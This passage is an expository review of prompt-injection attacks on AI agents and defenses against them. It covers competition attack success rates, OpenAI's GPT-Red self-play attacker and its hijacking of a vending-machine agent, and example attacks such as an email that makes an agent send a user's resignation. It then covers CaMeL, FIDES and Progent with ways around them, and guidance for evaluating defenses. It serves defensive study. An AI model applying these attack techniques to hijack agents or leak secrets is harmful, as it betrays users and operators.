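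Competitors successfully attacked every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest ASR, at 8.5% of attempts, and Kimi K2 was at 4.8%. The Claude and GPT-5 models had lower ASRs than the rest, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.5%. A model's score on a difficult science test was only weakly related to its ASR, and Dziemian and colleagues think training methods matter more than general ability.

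These rates look low partly because texts that competitors tried but never submitted for judging count as failures. Competitors could read the agent's response to a text before deciding whether to submit it. Across all models, the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

In the main competition, attackers broke all 37 scenarios at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Against Claude Opus 4.5, they broke 13 of 37, or 35%, although only 0.5% of attempts succeeded. Opus received about 12,000 attempts, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same independent 0.5% chance of success, attackers would have broken about 80% of the scenarios. The successes were evidently concentrated in scenarios where Opus had a real weakness, and the other 24 were much harder to break than the average suggests.

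Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single injection. Competitors had more help than real attackers usually do. They could read the conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which action to cause, and the organizers had asked vendors to turn off their extra filters. But the rate per attempt includes beginners' attempts and early failures, so a skilled attacker with a good injection could succeed much more often than 0.5% of the time. Competitors also kept succeeding at a roughly steady rate until the end, which suggests that they had not run out of ideas.

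The crowd was also effectively smaller than 464 people, since the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. One competitor's template, which presents the situation as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. Without that person, the competition might have made several models look safer.

### Attacks on strong models also work on weak ones

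After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. They took at most nine attacks per scenario from each model that competitors had beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, but 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

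Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit something basic about how models follow instructions to beat a well-trained model, whereas simpler tricks work on a weak one. Competitors could also adapt a text from one model for use on another, which may inflate these rates, and 44 attacks is a small sample. Still, the difference between the two directions is large. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also notes this difference, and argues that evaluations have to keep changing because attackers tailor their methods to each target.

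A developer who collects attacks on a cheap open model and replays them on a strong one could therefore measure an ASR of zero and learn very little. Opus would have scored perfectly against the Qwen3 VL attacks, although competitors had broken it in 13 scenarios.

By July 2026, even the competition's own attacks had lost much of their value as a test. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) replayed human attacks from it on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and none succeeded, since the only recorded success was a grading error. This is real progress, because many of the same attacks had worked on earlier GPT models. But the attacks were adapted only to the models of late 2025, so on GPT-5.6 they are static and can't show how well new attackers would do. Gray Swan also gave each company only the attacks on its own models and on open ones, so the replay may have left out the 44 that beat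 Opus.

### GPT-Red and self-play

OpenAI now produces many of its test attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained to write them and does not release. It started from GPT-5.5 and trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defending models learn by competing. One round of training works as follows:

1. The program picks a task, a defending model and a goal for the attacker, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
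2. It chooses a place for the injection, usually a single tool result or file.
3. GPT-Red drafts texts, tests them on the defender, reads the results and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject texts that change anything a real attacker couldn't, and GPT-Red earns nothing for those.
5. The defender continues its task with the injection in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
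6. Training makes the behavior that earned rewards more likely in both models.

Early trials used one defender, and the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks that beat that defender. With several defenders, it had to find each one's weakness. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that beat one often failed on others. Wallace and colleagues also tried training only the attacker, which made it better against the defender it trained against and worse against unfamiliar ones.

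OpenAI's own summary, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a replica of the Gray Swan competition, compared with 13% for humans. Wallace and colleagues say the comparison is between average success rates, so the 13% is probably the average for individual human attacks. It can't be the share of scenarios that the whole crowd broke in the original competition, because people broke GPT-5.1 in at least 13 scenarios there, or about a third. That minimum follows from the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues reran, which include 109 that had beaten GPT-5.1, with at most nine from any scenario.

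GPT-Red's attacks are therefore much stronger than a typical human attack, but this doesn't show that GPT-Red beats a crowd of human attackers. It could also query the target repeatedly before submitting, and GPT-5.5 without that access did about as well as the humans. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practiced on a simulation and then used what it had learned on the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. An outsider with a good copy of a product could practice attacks the same way.

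### How much GPT-5.6 improved

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It had already used weaker versions of the attacker on earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the summary. The results for GPT-5.6 vary widely with the test:

| Test | Failure rate of GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the Gray Swan competition, replayed | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
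| GPT-Red writing new attacks in the replica of the competition | Below 4% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| Strong attacks and whole scenarios held out of training | 11% to almost 50% |

GPT-5.6 resists prompt injection much better than earlier models. Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning succeeded 94.8% of the time on GPT-5.1. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, GPT-5.6 failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. In the replica, each new model since GPT-5.3 did better than the one before. OpenAI also reports that ordinary abilities didn't suffer, so the model isn't simply refusing more.

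The last row of the table shows the model's worst results and is probably the most useful, because it comes closest to measuring how the model handles what it wasn't trained on. Some of those failures are errors in the tests rather than successful attacks. The rates in the replica are also averages over attempts, so an attacker who can keep trying would succeed more often, though a few weak scenarios may account for most of the successes.

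GPT-Red learned by attacking models up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The test in the replica was adaptive in the sense that GPT-Red could revise its texts after seeing GPT-5.6 respond. But OpenAI had not retrained GPT-Red against GPT-5.6. A successor to GPT-Red that trains against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

### Retraining Atlas and Gemini

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI had already used a trained attacker to test the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker sends each draft attack to a simulator, which returns the agent's actions and full reasoning. Outsiders don't see that reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over them. Attackers who could read Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning had a similar advantage in the DeepMind study.

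One attack it found was an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. OpenAI plans to repeat this cycle, and says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It didn't publish ASRs from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped.

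Google published such figures for Gemini in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers generated successful attacks on Gemini 2.0, paired them with safe responses and used the pairs to train Gemini 2.5. They then replayed old attacks and ran three attack methods afresh: TAP and actor-critic, which write natural language, and beam search, which adds random-looking tokens. To succeed, a new attack had to make the agent leak a passport number through an email or a calendar event.

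| Attack | ASR on Gemini 2.0 | ASR on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacks, replayed | 92% | 18% |
| TAP, email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP, calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic, email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor-critic, calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search, email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam search, calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

The success rate of the new attacks fell by about 47 percentage points on average, so the training clearly helped. But a team that only replayed the old attacks would have reported an attack success rate of 18% for a model that TAP could beat 94.6% of the time. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar, which may partly explain TAP's success on the calendar. It can't be the whole explanation, because beam search failed completely there.

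The training attacks were also derived from texts that TAP itself had written. Training on one attacker's output may therefore not stop even that same attacker when it runs again. DataSentinel had a similar problem because its training covered only the attacks that a weak search could find.

Adaptive attacks aren't always stronger than fixed ones. When Shi and colleagues tested three attacks on eight other defenses for Gemini 2.0, the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one in 8 of the 24 combinations. They suspect that some defenses gave the search misleading feedback without making the model safer. Evaluators should therefore run both fixed and adaptive attacks and report the higher ASR.

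### Training against past opponents

If each side replies only to the other's latest move, they can end up repeating the same moves. With the two invented defenses, if the provider releases A, attackers turn to attack 2 and succeed 80% of the time. The provider trains against attack 2 and releases B, which lowers the ASR to 20%. Attackers go back to attack 1 and reach 70%, and the provider's best reply is A, which lowers the ASR to 10%.

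A provider that tests each release only against the attack it has just trained on will report an attack success rate of 10% or 20% every time, even though attackers will reach 70% or 80%.

In simple games, a player can avoid this trap by responding to the opponent's whole history. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that if both players in a finite zero-sum game keep choosing the best reply to the other's average past play, their average play approaches minimax strategies. Here the provider would end up using A about 5/12 of the time. The theorem assumes that the players know all the available actions, and nobody knows every possible injection, but it gives a reason to keep old opponents in training.

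Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, tested this on the small open model Qwen3.5-9B. The attacker can inject text several times during one task and sees how the agent reacted to earlier attempts. The attacker and defender each train against current and past versions of the other. Stronger models then demonstrate how to finish tasks safely under attack, and the defender learns from the successful demonstrations.

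| Training | ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, adaptive attacks | Tasks finished safely under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Fixed attacks only | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Self-play without past opponents | 4.6% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Self-play with past opponents | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then demonstrations | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Past opponents helped a little, but most of the final improvement came with the demonstrations. The three middle rows have nearly the same results under the fixed attacks, although their adaptive ASR ranges from 25.8% to 31.0%.

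The attacker in this test revised its texts during a task, but its parameters were the same for every defender. It had not trained against the finished model, so the 0.2% isn't a best-response ASR. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training two models together can leave weaknesses that others can exploit.

Their reward for the defender also reflects a judgment about risk. The defender gets 1 for finishing a task safely, −0.2 for failing to finish it and −1 if the attack succeeds. If a defender that continues will either finish safely, with probability q, or be hijacked, its expected reward for continuing is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. This is better than the −0.2 for stopping whenever q is above 40%. A provider would presumably want a much higher threshold for an assistant that can move money, and could get one by increasing the penalty for a successful attack.

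### How long each release has to last

A provider that retrains often can respond to attackers, but it is still like the leader in a Stackelberg game, because it commits to each release until the next one. Attackers can study the release in the meantime, and retraining can't undo what has already happened to a user's inbox. Like that leader, the provider has to predict the attackers' reply before it commits. An internal attacker like GPT-Red helps it do so, though the prediction is only as good as the internal attacker.

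The success of the defense then depends partly on how often the provider updates it. In the example with A and B, suppose attackers need 10 days to find the attack that beats each new release, and the ASR averages 15% during those days and 75% afterward. If the provider alternates between A and B every 30 days, the ASR averages 55% over time. If it alternates every 12 days, the ASR averages 25%. The random mixture of A and B had an ASR of 45% without any updates, so alternating does better only if the provider updates more than once every 20 days.

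The attackers in this example would soon need fewer than 10 days, because they would remember both attacks and try them on the first day. The ASR would then stay near 75% however often the provider switched. Fast updates help only if they introduce defenses that attackers haven't already beaten.

Updates can also make attacks unprofitable. The attacker in the earlier example spends $1,000 to find a text and has to send it to about 220 inboxes to recover the cost. At 20 inboxes a day, that takes just over 11 days. If the provider blocks the text after 10 days, the attacker loses about $100. But if a slightly altered version still works and costs $50 to find, the update hardly matters.

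OpenAI doesn't say how long its retraining cycle for Atlas takes. The time that matters starts when an attacker finds a weakness, which the provider may not notice for weeks. OpenAI's plan includes copying techniques it sees attackers use and training against them. Attackers who know this can save a working injection for a few valuable targets, which gives the provider fewer chances to see it.

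## Defenses that restrict what an agent can do, whatever the attacker writes

Retraining makes a model less likely to follow an injection, but a provider can test the retrained model only against injections that somebody has thought of. Some designers instead assume that an injection will sometimes fool the model, and limit what the agent can do when that happens. They claim their defenses are secure against any text an attacker could write.

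### Bounding the best response by argument

In the Stackelberg game, a restriction takes options away from the attacker. If an agent has no way to send email during a task, no wording will make it send one. This gives an upper bound on the best-response ASR:

ASR*(D) ≤ the share of scenarios in which the actions that D permits are enough to achieve the attacker's goal.

The tool filter in the original AgentDojo study is a simple example. The study measured an ASR of 7.5%, and the right tools for the user's task were enough for the attacker in 17% of scenarios. If the filter always picks exactly those tools, its best-response ASR is between these two figures, sampling error aside. Searching for attacks can only establish the lower bound, while the upper bound comes from checking which attacks the permitted tools allow.

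The upper bound stays the same however many times an attacker tries, and it holds even if the attacker knows the design. To get the bound below 17%, a defense has to distinguish good uses of a tool from bad ones, since an assistant that is allowed to email Bob can usually email an attacker too.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL is a design from Google DeepMind, published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

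1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email. The planning model never sees it.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the email and returns Bob's address. This model has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
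4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, and so is no more trustworthy than the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a rule that reminders may go only to trusted recipients. If Bob's supposed address isn't on the trusted list, it can ask the user to approve the message.

An injection in the email can still fool the quarantined model, but it can't add a step that deletes messages or forwards password resets, because the planning model wrote the program before anyone opened the email. The worst it can do here is replace Bob's address with the attacker's, and the rule in the last step is meant to catch that.

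Willison proposed the first three steps in 2023, but CaMeL's designers pointed out that they weren't enough. If a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and Bob's address is in the meeting notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can replace the address with their own and receive the document. CaMeL therefore attaches tags, called capabilities, to each piece of data to record where it came from and who may read it. The interpreter carries these tags over to anything computed from the data.

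According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. None of the injection attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded.

### FIDES and its labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that also tracks where data comes from but lets the agent plan as it goes. Every piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

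Two rules use these labels. The agent may take a consequential action only if untrusted data didn't influence the decision, and it may send information only to people allowed to read it. The first rule would stop an ordinary agent from taking any consequential action after reading a single stranger's email, because everything it does afterward counts as untrusted.

FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading it. If the plan depends on the text, a quarantined model can answer a narrow question about it, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker can still make the answer false, but a yes or no can't contain injected instructions, so a policy may allow the agent to act on it.

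Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with a static attack. Without any checks, an ordinary agent fell for 152 injections. With the checks on, neither FIDES nor the ordinary agent fell for any, once the researchers had removed cases that AgentDojo had misjudged or that the policy deliberately allowed. FIDES's extra machinery therefore contributes usefulness rather than security. These are the shares of tasks completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking:

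| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with checks and 84% for the ordinary agent without them. Costa and colleagues describe the loss as modest. That description fits their results with the stronger model o1, where FIDES did only 6.3% worse than an ordinary agent, but that comparison left out the policy checks. Many of the failures in banking were intended, because several tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the first rule forbids.

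### Progent and its shrinking permissions

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes a lighter approach that works with existing agents. It checks each tool call against a list of rules about tools and their arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. A language model writes the first list from the user's request.

Some tasks need more permissions after the agent has started. If a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed, nobody knows until the agent reads the list that it will need to summarize the inbox and post the summary on Slack. Progent therefore lets the language model propose new rules after each tool result. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules permit any call that the old ones didn't. Progent adopts the new rules automatically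 unless they do, in which case someone has to approve the change. Even if an injection fools the model, it can't widen the agent's permissions without approval.

Shi and colleagues reduced the ASR on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little loss of usefulness. In these main tests, however, they approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the guarantee did not apply. The 1.0% therefore measures how well GPT-4o wrote rules under a static attack. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, the ASR fell to 0%. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer's workload was light, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness.

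### What the guarantees leave out

All three guarantees hold only if the policy is right. CaMeL's users have to write and maintain security rules, and Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits that he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's permission system. If the system asks the user whenever the rules are unclear, people who see many approval requests start to accept them without reading, and the attacker can then target the user instead of the model.

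FIDES depends on correct labels, which were easy to assign in its test. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels were certain to match the attacks. An operator has to label data without knowing where attacks will come from. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* adds that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so it doesn't protect against untrusted data that someone forgot to label.

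Even a correct policy allows some harm. If a user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, an injection can make the quarantined model omit an urgent message without the agent violating the policy. CaMeL and Progent both explicitly exclude attacks that only change text. Shi and colleagues also dropped two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent toward a particular hotel, arguing that someone who controls the hotel information could mislead a human reader just as easily. That is a fair reason not to count these attacks against Progent, but a successful one still sends the user to the wrong hotel.

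The problem is more serious for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents. The planning model can't know in advance what the screen will show, so it writes a plan with many branches. An attacker can't add a branch, but can use a fake button to trick the agent into taking a dangerous existing one, which the paper calls branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes a defense that checks the agent's web requests, but it can't evaluate the meaning of free text inside a valid request. If the agent enters a branch that the plan didn't anticipate, permissions meant for another part of the task may also remain available.

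Software can also enforce a correct policy incompletely. Suppose a quarantined model reads a private file and a stranger's message, and the program then visits a public website that the stranger runs. If the message gets the model to cause an error whenever the file contains a certain word, the program stops before the visit. The stranger can tell from the missing visit that the word is there, although the agent never sent them any private data. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two indirect leaks like this against their own system, one of which used errors. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, in which errors can redirect a program in ways that are hard to analyze beforehand. FIDES doesn't cover indirect leaks either. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing them would mean blocking almost every public action after the agent had read anything private.

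### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

The usefulness figures from AgentDojo are probably too favorable to defenses that rely on a plan. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new data. They built 60 tasks that all require this, such as a purchase where the checkout page tells the agent to log in first. These tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party.

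CaMeL lost much of its usefulness on these tasks because it depends heavily on the initial plan. Progent also became much less useful, which Li and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of writing accurate rules for a larger set of tools. They conclude that none of the defenses they tested is ready for real deployment. That conclusion seems too broad for a company whose agent does one predictable job, such as paying invoices to approved suppliers, but it is a real objection to using these systems for a general assistant.

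*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL was the most effective of ten defenses overall, but on four of five models it also reduced ordinary usefulness more than any other defense. Progent reduced it by at most 7 percentage points in the same AgentDojo tests. An operator comparing the two is choosing between a stronger restriction and a more useful agent, and a restriction helps only if the agent is still worth running.

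### Testing Progent with an adaptive attack

A guarantee covers the enforcement of the rules, so an adaptive attacker would target whatever writes them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*, a June 2026 study by the company LaunchSafe, tried this against Progent. The researchers wrote one injection template that disguised the malicious action as a necessary, already authorized step, hoping that the model writing Progent's rules would permit it. Progent ran in its default configuration, which allowed the rules to expand.

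Both the agent and the rule-writing model were Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The tests used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, combined with all of the attacker's goals there. The attack success rates are averages over three runs:

| Environment | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
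| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office suite | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

On average the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, so it was not the best attack against this defense. The researchers suspect that the polite disguise loosened the rules but also made the injection less convincing to the agent, and that this lost more successes than the looser rules gained. The low figure may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defense.

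The adaptive average had a standard deviation of only 0.04 percentage points across the three runs, but all three used the same template on the same tasks, with the agent's randomness set to zero. Their agreement shows that the measurement is repeatable but doesn't indicate how another template would perform. An attacker would revise the wording after each failure, or try to reach the goal using only calls the rules allow. The researchers acknowledge that they tried neither. The office suite adds nothing to the comparison, because the small model did not follow the injections there even without a defense.

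Progent also hurt the agent's performance much more in this test than in its developers' own. Under the standard attack, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks with Progent and 45.2% without it, and runs with Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A small model probably writes worse rules than GPT-4o.

Ma and colleagues ran a stronger test, AutoDojo, in which a language model uses the scores of earlier injections to write a better one, six times for each of the attacker's goals. The attacker sees only how often each injection succeeds and isn't told which defense is running. Against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, this search reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 7.7%, compared with 5.1% for the best of four earlier adaptive methods. Progent was the only one of five defenses that had nearly stopped the static attack against which adapting brought no clear gain. The same search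 raised the ASR against the detector PIGuard from 0% to 28%.

This is better evidence for Progent than the single template, although six revisions are few compared with the hundreds of attempts in other studies. Ma and colleagues also found that Progent remained effective when the user let outside data determine the agent's actions, as in a request to do everything on an online to-do list. Detectors did worst on those tasks, because an injection there can look like ordinary data. Progent often allowed only tools that read data on these tasks, so the attacker had no harmful call to trigger.

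### An output filter that leaked nothing

Restrictions can also apply to a chatbot's replies. In an April 2026 study of direct injection, Deep and colleagues tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. The attacker tried to extract three secrets, including a login token, from the chatbot's hidden instructions. Defenses that relied on the model to protect the secrets all failed when used alone. The two that lasted longest were ranking instructions by priority, which failed in round 247, and repeating security rules at both ends of the prompt, which failed in round 277.

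The output filter is a few lines of ordinary code that block any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues ran it three times by itself and three times with the other defenses. Each run had 500 rounds of ten attacks. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although six runs would total 30,000.

However, the scoring program checked for almost the same thing as the filter. It counted a leak if a reply contained a secret, the chatbot's name or at least seven consecutive words of the instructions. A working filter removes such replies before the program scores them, so it would have counted almost no leaks however good the attacks were. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss a secret that the model rewords, encodes or spells out letter by letter.

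The attacker also used this score to decide which attacks to develop. An attack that extracted a secret in encoded form would have scored zero, and the search would probably have dropped it. The attacker therefore had little feedback for adapting to the filter, although it did adapt to the other defenses.

The filter guarantees that no reply contains the exact text it looks for, whatever the input, but replies can still reveal the secret in other ways. Suppose the secret is a code of eight characters, each a letter or a digit. There are 36⁸ such codes, or about 2.8 trillion, so 42 truthful yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one. A filter that looks for the code would pass every answer. The study didn't test whether an attacker could get a model to answer that many questions correctly.

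Exact matching also requires the operator to know the secret in advance, so it works for a login token that the operator put in the prompt but not for a password-reset link that just arrived in a user's inbox. It can also miss an injection that makes an assistant delete messages, because that attack needn't reveal any text.

The same study contains a partial exception to its claim about defenses that rely on the model. When the researchers combined every defense except the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none scored above 0.10. A single secret would have scored 0.30, so no secret got out in a form the scoring could detect. Layering evidently helped, but it doesn't guarantee that further attacks would fail.

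Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping secrets out of the prompt. If a separate service holds the login token and uses it on the model's behalf, the model never has the token and so can't reveal it in any encoding. An attacker might still get the model to misuse the service, so the operator would also need to restrict the model's calls to it.

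## How attack success should be reported

By 2019, researchers had broken most published defenses for image classifiers, often soon after publication. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) responded in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* with a checklist for testing such defenses. It begins with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, the claim that a defense works is either impossible or trivial to disprove by experiment.

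Prompt injection results also need a statement of the attacker's limits, because an ASR of 2% could come from a stranger with one copied email or a team of AI agents with hundreds of attempts. Carlini and colleagues mostly limit how far the attacker may change each image, but text has no comparable limit. A standard for prompt injection therefore has to limit what the attacker can see and what resources it can use.

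They also warn against following their list mechanically, because a worthless defense could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defenses of the time did not satisfy all of them. The same warning applies to the items below.

### The system and the attacker

An evaluator should freeze the system before testing it and record everything that affects its behavior, including the model version, protective prompt, filter thresholds, tools and permissions. Releasing the code helps others check the result. Carlini and colleagues mention a team that re-tested defenses from a 2018 conference and spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

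The model's name alone doesn't identify the system. The newsletter writer thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's two latest products are the same model with different safeguards. In the previous release, the safeguards passed some requests to a fallback model. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of that release ran on the fallback. An evaluator who had sent the same attacks straight to the main model would have missed those successes.

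A report should also state what access the attacker had. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs in assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works. They allow the defender a small secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it with queries. A report should list each secret and the feedback the attacker received. In the DeepMind study, an attempt that called the right tool but got one of three values wrong scored 0.82 out of 1, so the attacker could tell it was close.

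A report should state the attacker's budget in computation, money and human hours as well as queries. Nasr and colleagues note that the gradient attack GCG normally takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a string of 20 tokens. The DeepMind agents had 320 queries per scenario, but a much more capable model wrote each text. The report should also separate practice on the attacker's own copy from attempts on the live target, because the operator of a live email assistant has a chance of noticing only the attempts on the live target.

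Finally, the report should say which model or people wrote the attacks, how they adapted them, and whether the developer had trained the defense against the same attacker. It should also date the test, because a stronger attacker can make the score obsolete. Carlini and colleagues say that if a defense claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack cut it to 80%, everyone should cite 80% from then on. If a later test raises a defense's ASR from 1% to 95%, new comparisons should use 95%.

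### The strongest attack, its budget and its cost

The main score should be the highest ASR that any tested attack reached within the stated access and budget. An average over attacks is easy to manipulate. If one attack succeeds in 60% of scenarios, adding nine that never work lowers the average to 6%, even though the defense hasn't changed. Apart from sampling error, the highest measured ASR is a lower bound on the best-response ASR, and the report should label it that way.

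The evaluator should also show how the ASR grows with the budget. Suppose defense E has an ASR of 5% after one attempt and 60% after 100, while F has 15% and 20%. An operator who can block attackers after a single failure should choose E. If attackers can practice on their own accounts, F is much safer. If the report gave only one point on each curve, the defense that looked better would depend on which budget the evaluator happened to choose.

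Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps in an attack to see whether it succeeds more often. If it does, the original attack had too few steps. The DeepMind attack on Gemini 4 Argon fails this check, because its attack success rate rose from 13% at 150 attempts to 34% at 320. A report should therefore present the 34% as a point on a rising curve.

An attacker with no limits may eventually beat almost any defense that relies on a model's judgment, which would make every worst-case ASR 100%. Carlini and colleagues faced the same problem with images, and they recommend measuring how much an unlimited attack had to change the image, since its success rate should always be 100%. For text, evaluators could report the median number of queries to a first success. With the strongest DeepMind attacker, that median is below 150 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, because the attacker had succeeded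 in 66% of scenarios by 150 queries. For Gemini 4 Argon, the median is above 320, the number of queries at which the test stopped.

Cost per success puts the same information in money:

cost per success = total spending on all scenarios, including failed ones ÷ number of scenarios broken.

If 100 searches cost $3 each and five succeed, the cost per success is $60. If none succeeds, the evaluator can report only that $300 of searching produced no successful attack. Cost per success fits providers' stated goals. Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledges that no model is completely immune and describes its goal as making attacks harder and more expensive.

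An attack that never succeeds against a defense may be broken, so the evaluator should also run it without the defense. Carlini and colleagues recommend this for image classifiers. For an agent, the evaluator can also put the attacker's goal in the user's own request. If the agent can't carry out the task even then, its failure to do so under attack is not evidence that it resisted the attack.

### Averages and per-scenario maxima

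Suppose an evaluator runs three attacks on 100 scenarios and each succeeds in 20. The average attack success rate (ASR) and the ASR of the best single attack are both 20%. But an attacker who can pick the right attack for each scenario succeeds wherever at least one of the three works. If all three work in the same 20 scenarios, the attacker still gets 20%. If no two work in the same scenario, the attacker gets 60%. If their successes are independent, the figure is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

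The difference lies in the order of two operations:

- best single attack: average each attack over the scenarios, then take the maximum;
- best attack per scenario: take the maximum in each scenario, then average.

The second result can't be lower than the first. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the second, although they say the two are often close for image classifiers. The gap may be larger for prompt injection. In the contests that Jain and colleagues ran, three attacking models together found about twice as many distinct successes as the best model found alone.

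The per-scenario figure applies to an attacker who can rehearse on a copy of the assistant or send all three emails, while the 20% figure applies to one who has a single attempt and no way to practice. Readers can calculate both if the evaluator publishes a table of which attacks succeeded in which scenarios.

Luck can inflate the per-scenario figure. Suppose an evaluator runs three attacks once each in every scenario, and each attack has a 20% chance of working on any run in any scenario, so none is better than another. About 49% of scenarios will have at least one success, but an attacker who resends the successful text will succeed only 20% of the time. The 49% is a valid ASR for three attempts. To measure how well the chosen texts work in a single attempt, the evaluator has to run them again and count only the new results.

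### What zero successes in 100 trials rules out

An attack that succeeds with probability p has a (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ chance of failing all 100 independent trials. This chance falls to 5% when p is 2.95%, so 100 failures put a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the attack's success rate. (The usual two-sided interval goes up to 3.6%.) After n straight failures, the one-sided bound is roughly 3/n, so an evaluator needs about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

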